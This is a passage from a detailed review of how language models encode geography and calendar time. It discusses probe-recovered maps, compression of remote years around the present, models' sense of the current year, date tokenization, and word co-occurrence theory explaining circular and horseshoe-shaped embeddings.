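Until someone runs these tests, the best evidence comes from comparing results obtained with and without a probe. Zhou and colleagues didn't fit a probe to locations, so a list of railway stations can't have caused the blurring they found in BERT. Rare mention therefore probably causes some of the blurring, at least in BERT.

South America and Oceania have high errors on recovered maps, yet Llama 3 named the right country for 77% of large South American cities, compared with 71% of European ones, and for 28 of the 30 in Oceania. This suggests that their errors come partly from the probe, the list, or the size of the countries. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the maps came from Pythia and the answers from Llama 3, a stronger model. Accuracy on large cities is also weak evidence of accuracy on small islands. When Decoupes and colleagues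 asked about capitals instead, Llama 3's score for Oceania dropped to 79%, compared with 90% for Europe.

### Newer and multilingual models

Training on more languages has had mixed results as a remedy. Godey and colleagues found in their probes that the multilingual models XLM-R and mGPT did worse than comparable models trained mainly on English. Multilingual BERT's vocabulary includes 11% of large African cities, compared with 5% for the original BERT, but it is also more than three times as large. As the table above shows, multilingual BERT was worse than the original at naming cities' countries, which Decoupes and colleagues attribute partly to weaker handling of questions in English. Zhou and colleagues found that its country names had much the same regional pattern as BERT's.

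The language of the input also matters. Faisal and Anastasopoulos repeated their analysis on machine translations of the same American news sentences. For Russian, Greek and Korean, the multilingual models linked neighbouring countries less than half as well as they did for English and French. These models are all small and at least four years old, so today's multilingual models may not do as badly.

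Most measurements on more recent models are based on the models' answers. In *GPSBench*, accuracy at naming a place from its coordinates was 14.7% for North America, 11.0% for Western Europe and 2.6% for South Asia. *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), which asked models to reconstruct travel routes, also found worse results for Africa, South America, South Asia, Oceania and the Middle East. For Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, the difference between Africa and North America was as large as 50%. GPT-4.1 did unusually well on South Asia, but most of the South Asian routes were hiking trails in Bhutan, so the result may not represent the region as a whole.

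Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, studied both the activations and the answers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models for the 1,000 largest towns in mainland France. They fitted probes to 100 of the towns and tested them on the other 900. The probes generally did best when the prompt asked for the coordinates in French. They did worse when the models were compressed by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed models with 70 or 72 billion parameters were no better than uncompressed ones with 7 or 14 billion, so a blurred map can also come from how a model is run.

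Some Mistral and Llama models introduced a separate distortion in their answers by leaving out the minus sign that marks a longitude as west of Greenwich. This reflected Brittany across the Greenwich meridian, so the westernmost towns ended up furthest east. Brest, at the western tip of France, would appear in Champagne.

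## Compressed eras and the pull of the present

Recovered timelines are also distorted. The probe's shrinkage compresses every era by about the same proportion, but some studies report a less even pattern, in which recent years are spread out and remote ones are crowded together. This resembles *logarithmic compression*, in which equal intervals look smaller the farther they lie from a reference point.

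The main evidence on calendar years comes from similarity ratings rather than a probe. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a million ratings per model. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, four from the Llama 3 family and six from Qwen2.5. As a control, the researchers repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year".

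### Three distances between years

Li and colleagues subtracted each rating from 1 to get a distance, then tested how well three formulas predicted these distances. One is the plain logarithmic distance:

$$d_{\log}(i,j) = |\log i - \log j|$$

The distance between two numbers depends on their ratio, so 10 and 20 are much further apart than 500 and 510. Earlier research found this pattern in models' ratings of numbers. It matches the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which holds that people perceive differences relative to the size of what they are comparing.

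Another is the edit distance, which treats years as strings of characters and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Going from 1605 to 1615 takes one change, but going from 1999 to 2000 takes four.

Li and colleagues designed the remaining formula, the reference distance, for this study. It measures each year from a reference year *R*, which they set to 2025:

$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \begin{cases} \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big| & \text{if both years are on the same side of } R \\ \log|R-i| + \log|R-j| & \text{if they are on opposite sides} \end{cases}$$

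The years 2005 and 2015 are 20 and 10 years before 2025, so the distance between them is log(20/10), or about 0.69. The years 1605 and 1615 are 420 and 410 years before 2025, so the distance between them is log(420/410), or about 0.024. The recent decade is therefore about 29 times as long as the remote one on this scale.

The plain logarithm instead makes the decade from 1605 to 1615 slightly longer than the one from 2005 to 2015, because the ratio 1615/1605 is larger than 2015/2005. It also bends very little between 1525 and 2524, since a year at the start is only about 1.7 times as long as a year at the end. A good fit to the plain logarithm over this range is therefore hard to distinguish from a good fit to evenly spaced years.

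### Which distance fits which model

Li and colleagues report that the reference distance predicts the year ratings best in most models. It was the best predictor in six of the 12, although in one of these, Qwen2.5-3B, it accounted for less than 4% of the variation. The edit distance was best in two models and the plain logarithm in two more. No formula predicted the ratings of the two smallest Llama models. The table gives R² for the other ten, and its last column shows how well the reference distance predicted the control ratings of plain numbers.

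| Model | Years: logarithmic | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
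| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

If the models arrange years around the present, the reference distance should fit years better than it fits plain numbers. It did so in only three of the ten models: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini. For GPT-4o, it was the best of the three formulas even for numbers. The plain logarithm showed a clearer change, as its score fell in all ten models when "number" became "year".

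The formula probably explains some of this. It adds the two logarithms when a pair of years straddles 2025, so 2015 is further from 2035 (4.6) than from 1625 (3.7). On average, two years on opposite sides of 2025 are about ten times as far apart as two on the same side. Whether a pair straddles 2025 accounts for over 90% of the variation in the formula's distances.

A model that only sorted years into past and future would therefore fit the reference distance very well without compressing anything. Sorting years by their first digit would work nearly as well, since that digit changes from 1 to 2 in 2000, only 25 years before 2025. The scores in the table are not enough to distinguish either kind of sorting from logarithmic compression.

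The ratings themselves are better evidence. When Li and colleagues plotted them as a grid, pairs of years far from about 2025 appeared more similar than pairs near it, and this pattern became clearer as models got larger. The larger models therefore seem to treat distant years as more alike, but the study doesn't establish that the compression is logarithmic.

### Where the centre lies

In the version published at the AAAI conference, Li and colleagues explain that they fixed the reference year at 2025 to compare models fairly. When they fitted the year instead, they couldn't interpret the results, because the ratings also reflect how years look as numbers and strings.

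They did estimate the centre separately, by sliding a five-year window along the timeline and looking for where a model rated nearby years as least similar. The estimate was fairly clear for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

These estimates are all recent, which supports the idea of a pull towards the present, but the formula's results depend heavily on which one is used. If the reference year is 2010, the years 2005 and 2015 fall on opposite sides of it, and the decade between them becomes about 129 times as long as the one from 1605 to 1615, instead of 29 times.

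### Neurons and layers

A model could give compressed similarity ratings even if its internal timeline were evenly spaced, so Li and colleagues also looked inside the ten openly released models. They gave each model every value from 1525 to 2524 twice, labelled once as a year and once as a number, and picked out the neurons that responded much more strongly to the year label for over 95% of the values. These made up roughly 1% of the neurons, mostly in the middle and later layers.

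The researchers averaged the responses of the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference to each year. In several models, the average was lowest at one year and rose on both sides of it. They then predicted the neurons' responses in each layer from the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025. They fitted past and future years separately, so sorting years into past and future can't explain a good fit.

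The best logarithmic fit the researchers highlight has an R² of 0.756, for past years in layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B. Responses that rose in a perfectly straight line with distance from 2025 would score about 0.77 on the same test, so the result shows that these neurons track distance from roughly the present, but not that they compress it. To show compression, the researchers would have to compare the logarithm with a straight line.

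Li and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of the rating task, using each of the three distances as a target. In the smaller Llama models, the plain logarithm was the easiest to predict. In the larger ones, the reference distance became about as easy to predict by the final layers. In Qwen models, the probes' ability to predict the plain logarithm rose first, then fell sharply in later layers, where their ability to predict the reference distance peaked. The researchers conclude that models first encode a year as a number and later build a representation centred on the present.

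The late layers are hard to interpret, though, because by then the model is computing its rating. A probe that predicts the distance between two years from those activations may just be reading the answer the model is about to give. The probes also share the formula's weakness, since a signal that one year is in the past and the other in the future would be enough to predict most of the reference distance.

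Probes can also hide compression. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) analysed models' activations for numbers using principal component analysis, which doesn't use the true values, and partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with the true values, as a linear probe does. Both methods recovered the numbers in order, but only principal component analysis showed the gaps shrinking as the numbers grew. A method fitted to evenly spaced targets may favour combinations of activations that straighten the scale. The same could happen with years, so an evenly spaced timeline recovered by a probe doesn't prove that the activations are evenly spaced.

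### The crowded future

Models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. This is unsurprising, because historians have written about what changed between 1810 and 1820, but very little text distinguishes 2310 from 2320. Li and colleagues give much the same explanation.

To check whether the pattern comes from the training text, they took embeddings of the same thousand years from three commercial or openly released embedding models. Years in the distant past and the future clustered together, with future years especially close. The reference distance fitted the embeddings best in two of the three models, with R² of 0.64 and 0.57. In the third, Google's, the edit distance fitted better (0.54 against 0.52). They take this as evidence that the training text itself has a non-linear structure.

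But the embeddings measure text only indirectly, because embedding models are also trained neural networks. They split years into tokens and can pick up the same distortions as the models under study. Agreement between the two kinds of model shows that the pattern is common among networks trained on text, but not how much of it comes from the text and how much from training.

Direct counts are more informative. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public. They counted how often each year from 1900 to 2100 appeared in that text in phrases of the form "In 1995". The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of the main training and 2010 in the second, although the text ran to 2023. This makes sense if people keep writing about a year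 long after it ends.

Three of the centres (2010, 2011 and 2012) that Li and colleagues estimated are close to these peaks. Llama-3.1-70B's centre is 2010, but the training text of the smaller Llama 3.1 model ended in December 2023. The pull may therefore be towards the best-documented years rather than the latest ones. This is only suggestive, because the counts come from the training text of a different model family.

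### More than one current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model has a single internal estimate of the current year. They asked the model directly, and they also gave it fragments such as "In 1960 there" to see which verb it predicted next. "Was" implies that the year is past, while "is" or "will" implies that it is present or future. They defined the verb-based current year as the first one for which the present and future verbs together become more likely than the past ones.

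In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the verb-based year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text. When OLMo 2's training switched to a newer collection of text, its verb-based year moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024, depending on the size of the model. Counts of which verbs accompany which years in those two collections shifted in the same direction. So the boundary between past and future in a model's use of verbs closely follows its training text.

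The stated year is much less stable before fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on example instructions and replies. At that stage, OLMo 2's answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, and in one case varied by about 15 years with the wording of the question. After fine-tuning, the models gave 2023 for every wording. Shifting all the dates in the fine-tuning examples shifted the stated year by the same amount.

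The two measures also respond differently to instructions. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small OLMo 2 model what the current year was, trying each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model, which they had fine-tuned with a similar instruction, stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched tense at the right year only 1.7% of the time. Some newer models did better, but none was consistent. Of the nine Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models tested, Qwen3.5-27B had the best verb score, with verbs that matched the stated year for 53.3% of the years. Qwen3.5-9B's verbs matched for just 1.1%, although both models always stated the year they had been told.

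This complicates any account of compression around "the present". In OLMo 2, the most frequently mentioned year, the year when verbs change tense and the stated year are distinct, and an instruction can move one without moving another. Researchers could tell a model that the year is 1900 and repeat the similarity ratings. If the centre stayed near 2010, compression would depend on what the model learned from text rather than on the date it is given.

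Van Adrichem and colleagues also found a single direction in OLMo 2's activations that affects the choice of verb. When they replaced a year's value along this direction with another year's, the predicted tense usually changed to match. In early layers this worked over 90% of the time, even when the replacement value came from a four-digit number not used as a date. Models may therefore process any number between 1525 and 2524 partly as a year. If so, Li and colleagues' number control isn't clean, and this could be one reason the reference distance fitted plain numbers so well.

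### Calendar years and durations

A duration has a natural zero, so it can follow a logarithmic scale without a reference year. On that scale, the gap between one day and ten days equals the gap between one year and ten years because both are a factor of ten. To compress calendar years around the present, a model has to relate each year to some other date, or at least behave as though it did. Evidence for one kind of compression is therefore not evidence for the other.

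The evidence for durations is better. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied temporal horizon, or how far ahead an event lies. They used a language model to generate about 500 sentences, each in ten versions that differed only in the closing phrase, from "tomorrow" through "in a decade" to "in five hundred years". In each of seven models, they averaged the activations for each phrase and measured where the average fell along a direction that separates short horizons from long ones. Position along this direction followed the logarithm of the number of days, with an average R² between 0.905 and 0.954.

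This rules out a linear scale. On a linear scale running to five hundred years, everything from "tomorrow" to "in fifty years" would sit in the first tenth. It is less clear whether the scale is logarithmic, because the ten phrases increase by roughly similar factors. A model that encoded only their order, and spaced them equally, would produce almost the same pattern.

Gupta and Shenk compared the two explanations using a standard score that rewards good fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. The logarithm scored better in every model, but only by 2.6 to 4.8 points, short of the 6 they had set as the threshold for decisive evidence. Two straight segments on the logarithmic scale scored 11 to 20 points better than the single line, even after the penalty. They attribute the bend to very long horizons, which the models separate less than a pure logarithm would. They regard this as a refinement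 of the logarithmic law, but it also means the law isn't the best description of their data.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured how far apart activations were instead of fitting probes. The main tests used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with numbers from 1 to 1,000, durations from a second to a year, and distances from a metre to 1,000 km. A logarithmic scale fitted the gaps between activations better than an evenly spaced one in both models, for all three kinds of quantity, at each of the 16 layers in the main analysis.

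Yet both models did no better than chance when Cacioli had them choose the larger of two durations or distances. Compression can't explain this, because a logarithmic scale preserves the order of values. The models apparently encoded the durations without using them in these comparisons.

Gupta and Shenk found a similar split between attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The ten heads that most clearly encoded the horizon had almost no overlap with the ten that most affected the model's output.

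Phrases such as "in fifty years" describe a date by its distance from now, which makes them a possible link to calendar years. Neither study tested whether such a phrase and the matching calendar year have similar activations, so their results can't show that a model converts 1605 to "about 420 years ago" before compressing it.

### Dates cut into pieces

The way a tokenizer splits dates into tokens can distort a timeline before the model processes them. OLMo 2 receives 2002 as "200" and "2", so years in the same decade share their first token, while 1999 and 2000 share none. This could lead the model to group years by decade for reasons unrelated to history.

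*Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) shows that tokenizers can split full dates into pieces that mix the year with the month. For example, 20250312 becomes "202", "503" and "12". Heavier splitting was associated with drops in accuracy of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates, including historical and future ones. Larger models put the pieces back together in earlier layers. Some of the apparent blurring of remote years could therefore come from difficulty in reading the date, and this part should shrink as models grow.

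The effect also depends on the language. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on questions about dates and times in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. In Hausa and Arabic, models that split dates more heavily did much worse at date arithmetic, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.89. In English the correlation was only −0.17.

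They also fitted linear probes for the parts of a date. Models with higher probe scores tended to be more accurate overall in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75), but the link was weak in Hausa (0.10). The researchers suggest that in Hausa the difficulty comes earlier, when the model assembles the date from its pieces.

These correlations come from a small number of models that differ in many other ways. The probes also covered only 1990 to 2024, so the study can't show whether distant centuries are more compressed in Hausa than in English. It does show that a timeline measured in English may not describe how the same model handles dates in another language.

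### When compression is an error

Li and colleagues asked models how similar two years are, which is a different question from how many years separate them. Ten years separate 1605 from 1615 and 2005 from 2015, but a person could reasonably say that the second pair differs more, because smartphones and social media spread in between and most readers know of no comparable change in the first. The models' ratings therefore can't be checked against a correct answer. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would give the same ratings. The ratings would be evidence of an error only if the same model also got the number of years wrong when asked for it.

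A model with compressed activations can still represent elapsed time accurately, because a logarithm is reversible. It could store 1605 and 1615 very close together and still recover a gap of exactly ten years. Compression causes errors when the activations are noisy. Suppose that a model's estimate of how long ago something happened is typically off by 10%. The error is one year for an event in 2015 but 42 years for an event in 1605, so nearby dates in the seventeenth century become hard to tell apart.

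That can still be a sensible way to use limited precision. Cacioli draws on efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience that a system should represent common values more finely than rare ones. When small values are much more common than large ones, the best scale is roughly logarithmic. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli counted about six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a number ten times as large appeared about one-sixth as often.

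That count stops at 1,000, so it doesn't cover the years Li and colleagues used. The same argument would apply to calendar years if text mentions recent years far more often than distant ones. A model that distinguishes years more finely around 2010 than around 1610 would then make fewer mistakes on typical text than one with an even timeline, but it would be worse at ordering seventeenth-century events.

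## How word co-occurrence shapes the maps

Researchers can recover a crude map from text without a language model, just by counting which words appear near each other. Any distortion in such a map comes from the text or the counting method, so these maps show what a model could learn from its training text alone.

### Maps from newspapers and novels

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large US cities using mid-1990s articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, with three to five million words from each newspaper. Because two neighbouring cities may never appear in the same paragraph in samples this small, the researchers used latent semantic analysis. This method starts from a table of how often each word appears in each paragraph and condenses each word's row to 300 numbers. Two cities get similar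 numbers if they appear alongside similar words, even if they never appear together.

They then measured the similarity of every pair of cities and used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a plane so that similar pairs lie close together. No step used the cities' real coordinates, so the researchers couldn't have supplied the map themselves, as they might with a probe. But the method recovers only relative positions. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that nothing in the text showed which axis was latitude or which way was north.

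Across both coordinates together, the text map's correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The text maps therefore accounted for between 8% and 28% of the variation in the cities' positions, which is better than chance but rough. People did much better. When 28 students in Memphis marked the cities on a blank square, their average positions correlated above 0.8 with both latitude and longitude, while none of the newspapers exceeded 0.61 on either.

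Newspaper articles often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often the city names themselves appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion-word collection. The correlation was 0.32, about as good as with the newspapers, but direct counting used about 250,000 times as much text.

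The newspaper maps were usually less accurate for cities that the paper rarely mentioned. In the *New York Times*, the correlation was 0.24 for the 33 least-mentioned cities and 0.59 for the seven most-mentioned. This fits the idea that uneven mention of regions distorts a map.

However, errors also tended to be larger for cities near a newspaper's home. The *Los Angeles Times* had larger errors in the West than the two New York papers did, and smaller ones in the Northeast and Midwest. Rare mentions probably don't explain this, since a newspaper presumably writes a lot about nearby cities. Perhaps it writes about them for so many reasons that the surrounding words are a weaker clue to their location. The evidence is thin, though, because only three of the 50 cities were in the Northeast.

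Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. The characters mostly travel overland, so Tolkien probably names neighbouring places close together. Because Middle-earth is fictional, the result could not have come from facts about the Earth's geography, and it required only that Tolkien write consistently about where places were.

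### From counts to embeddings

These studies show that co-occurrence contains a map, but not what shape the map should take inside a model. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives that shape mathematically for static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, as Word2Vec does. Barenholtz uses embeddings of this kind as a control on probes.

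They began by counting how often each pair of words appeared within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving more weight to closer pairs. The text had 2.72 billion words, and they kept the 25,000 most common ones as the vocabulary. They then converted the counts into a table of scores:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

*P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is what that probability would be if the words occurred independently. The score is 0 if a pair appears together as often as chance predicts, 1 if it appears three times as often, and −2 if it never appears. It is always less than 2. The formula adjusts for how common each word is, so a year doesn't score higher just because it is mentioned often.

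Training gives each word a list of numbers and adjusts the lists so that the dot product of any two words' lists is as close as possible to that pair's score in the table. The dot product is the sum obtained by multiplying the lists' matching entries and adding the results. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that Word2Vec does approximately this.

The lists are much shorter than the vocabulary, so they can't reproduce every score. The best lists keep the table's strongest patterns, where a pattern is a set of values, one for each word. Multiplying the table by a pattern replaces each word's value with a weighted sum of all the words' values, using that word's scores as the weights. For certain patterns, called eigenvectors, this multiplies every value by the same number, the eigenvalue. The best embedding uses the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, one for each number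 in the list.

### Why the patterns are waves

Karkada and colleagues' main assumption, which they call translation symmetry, is that the score of two months, years or places depends only on the distance between them. January and February should therefore score about the same as November and December. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. They averaged the scores of all pairs of months with the same gap and used that average to predict each pair's score. The R² was 0.87, so the assumption holds well for months, though not perfectly.

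If the assumption holds, the eigenvectors are waves. Suppose the values follow the wave cos(*kx*), where *x* is the date and a larger *k* means a faster wave. Take the date *a* years after *x* and the date *a* years before it. Both are the same distance from *x*, so they get the same weight, *C*(*a*), and together they contribute

$$C(a)\,[\cos k(x+a) + \cos k(x-a)] = 2\,C(a)\cos(ka)\cdot\cos(kx)$$

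The right-hand side is the original wave multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on *x*. This is true for every distance *a*, so the whole sum is also a multiple of the original wave.

Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues because neighbouring dates have nearly the same value on them, so their contributions add up. On a fast wave, nearby highs and lows cancel. An embedding with room for only a few patterns therefore keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones.

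How quickly the eigenvalues fall depends on how the score changes with distance. For months and years, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve fits well:

$$C(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$$

Here Δ is the gap and σ (sigma) sets how far the association reaches. It falls to 37% of its starting value over a gap of σ, and to 14% over twice that. The eigenvalue of a wave is then

$$\lambda(k) = \frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2k^2}$$

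When σ = 50 years, a wave that repeats every 400 years has an eigenvalue about 150 times as large as one that repeats every 20 years. The embedding would therefore record a year's century much more strongly than its decade.

The formula gives the relative strength of the waves more accurately than their absolute strength. Real co-occurrence tables have both positive and negative eigenvalues, but the simplest version of the theory assumes none are negative.

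### Circles, horseshoes and sheets

The months repeat, so their two slowest waves, a cosine and a sine, go through one cycle a year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle with the months in order. The next pair goes through two cycles a year. Adding one of these as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, like the edge of a Pringle.

Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. May was out of place in the embeddings because "may" is also a verb. It was also out of place in Gemma's activations when the researchers gave the model only the word, but the distortion faded when they stated in the prompt that the word was a month.

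Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. The slowest wave runs roughly from one end of the timeline to the other, while the next one puts both ends on the same side and the middle on the other. Plotted against each other, these two waves look like a horseshoe. Further waves add ripples to it. The researchers found this curve for the years 1700 to 2020 in the Wikipedia embeddings and in Gemma. Gemma processes years one digit at a time, which added a separate distortion by giving years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar representations.

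Statisticians knew about horseshoe patterns long before language models. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, studied how often 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted differently from one another in 2005. They converted each difference *d* into 1 − *e*⁻ᵈ, which preserves small differences but compresses large ones. They proved that, after this conversion, evenly spaced points on a line produce sine and cosine waves, which together form a horseshoe.

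The real votes produced two horseshoes, one for each party. To reproduce this, the researchers used a model with two groups in which every member of one is equally far from every member of the other. Its strongest pattern mainly separates the groups, and the order within each group appears only in weaker patterns. The horseshoe shape appears whenever things lie along a line and the data is informative mainly about near neighbours, so a curved timeline is not a sign that a language model has learned anything special about history.

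Places need two dimensions, so they should form a curved sheet. Karkada and colleagues tested this with the 48 contiguous US states. They built an artificial table in which the score for each pair of states depended only on the distance between their centres, then computed the table's strongest patterns. These patterns varied gradually across the country, and similar ones appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, a commercial-style text embedding model and Gemma.

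The researchers compared the patterns and set the table's two constants by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the match for months, although they report that other constants give similar patterns. Gemma's strongest pattern separated out states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia. It was unrelated to location, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to spheres. If the score of two points depends only on the angle between them, the waves become spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. The three that vary most slowly are the *x*, *y* and *z* coordinates of each point, and the next five add finer detail. The researchers found this order in the activations of Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, for 188 stars and constellations. The angle between two objects, grouped into 10-degree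 steps, accounted for about half the variation in how similar their activations were.

They also found a weaker version of the sphere in word counts from four stargazing guides. But they had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because the guides' counts correlated with real positions in the sky, so the selection itself ensured some agreement. Their 17-million-word Wikipedia sample showed no such correlation, since it mostly used the names in other senses. A map therefore depends on text organised by location, and a large amount of other text doesn't make up for a lack of it.

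The study didn't cover places on Earth. If the same theory applies to them, the globe that jacob_drori recovered from Llama 3 is roughly what word statistics alone would produce.

### How many waves a probe needs

A linear probe can turn waves back into coordinates because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and it gets closer as more waves are added. Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the error for a very large number of evenly spaced points on a line or grid that wraps around at the edges. With the *r* strongest components in *D* dimensions, the best probe leaves unexplained a share of the variation no larger than

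$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left[\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right]^{-1}$$

where *V*_D is 2 for a timeline (*D* = 1) and π for a map (*D* = 2). With 100 components, the limit is about 1.2% for a timeline and 12% for a map. Halving the limit takes roughly twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map, because a map needs waves running in every direction.

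The timeline case was tested on the Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020, with probes fitted to 60 randomly chosen years and tested on the others. The error on the fitted years fell at about the predicted rate. The error on unseen years jumped when the number of components reached 60, because the probe then had just enough weights to fit every training year exactly, including chance patterns. A ridge penalty removed the jump.

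However, the penalty most strongly flattens the weak directions, which in this theory are the fast waves that distinguish neighbouring towns and consecutive years. If the theory carries over to language models, a penalised probe should therefore place continents and centuries fairly well but blur the detail within them. A probe fitted to only a few components should do the same.

### The circle without its months

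Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle arises because writers often mention neighbouring months together. In the Wikipedia table, they set the score of every pair of months to 0, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their embeddings came close to the original scores.

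The order of the months can be recovered from the other words they appear with. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so months that share many seasonal words end up with similar embeddings. When the researchers kept only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, the months' embeddings still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. Adding more words reduced the error, and seasonal words reduced it faster than random ones.

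To explain this, they treat the time of year as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects how often many words appear. Word *i* has a peak season *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

The function *g* is positive near the peak and negative far from it. If the season is the only thing linking two words, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)]$$

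where *K* measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. *K* depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the symmetry that the theory first assumed now follows from the model.

Erasing the months had little effect because the strength of the seasonal waves grows with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, and the edit set only 144 of the table's 625 million scores to zero. An embedding with as many numbers per word as there are words in the vocabulary could have reproduced those zeros, but one with only 1,000 numbers per word has to rely on patterns that many words share.

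Latent semantic analysis also uses this kind of indirect evidence, which may be why Louwerse and Zwaan could get a map from a few million words, while direct counting took a trillion. The argument also suggests that a distortion would be hard to correct by editing a few sentences. Adding sentences that name Lagos and Accra together would hardly move them on the map if thousands of other words still associated them with different places.

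### Long gaps look alike

The theory also predicts how distances in the embedding relate to real ones. The squared distance between two lists of numbers is each list's dot product with itself, added together, minus twice their dot product with each other. With the exponential curve, this gives

$$\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 = C(0) + C(0) - 2\,C(\Delta) = 2\,(1 - e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$$

The table shows the result for σ = 50 years.

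| Gap in years | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 1.96 | 1.40 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

Two years that are 200 years apart are only about 7% farther apart in the embedding than two that are 100 years apart, and beyond that the distance barely changes. Karkada and colleagues had to shift the curve by a constant to fit the data on years, but the constant cancels out of this calculation.

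A probe can still distinguish 1720 from 2020 because it uses position along the curve, not the straight-line distance between its ends. But if a researcher judges a timeline by the similarity between pairs of dates, all long gaps will look about the same, even if the text covers every century in the same way. On a map, the similarity between pairs of cities should also level off at long distances.

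Dropping the fast waves also distorts the ends of the timeline. With σ = 50 and years from 1700 to 2020, the slowest wave peaks around 1961 and then falls, so on that wave alone 2020 has the same value as the early 1900s. The wave also reverses near the start of the timeline. A probe needs the faster waves to correct for these reversals, so the ends may stay compressed if a penalty weakens those waves. Karkada and colleagues likewise found that, in simulated square grids, the embeddings reproduced the centre well but distorted the edges.

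### Why remote eras might still shrink

None of this explains why models would compress remote eras more than recent ones. The exponential curve depends only on the gap between two dates, so 1605 and 1615 would be as far apart on the map as 2005 and 2015. Folding affects both ends of the timeline equally. This follows from Karkada and colleagues' formula, though they don't discuss it. If models do compress the distant past on something like a logarithmic scale, the cause must be a departure from symmetry or something outside the theory.

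When distances between years level off, the timeline can look unevenly compressed from a fixed year. Seen from 2020, the years 1600 and 1700 are almost equally far away because both distances have levelled off. But 1600 and 1700 are still as far from each other as 1920 and 2020. In the ratings that Li and colleagues collected, however, models rated pairs of remote years as more similar than pairs of recent years with the same gap.

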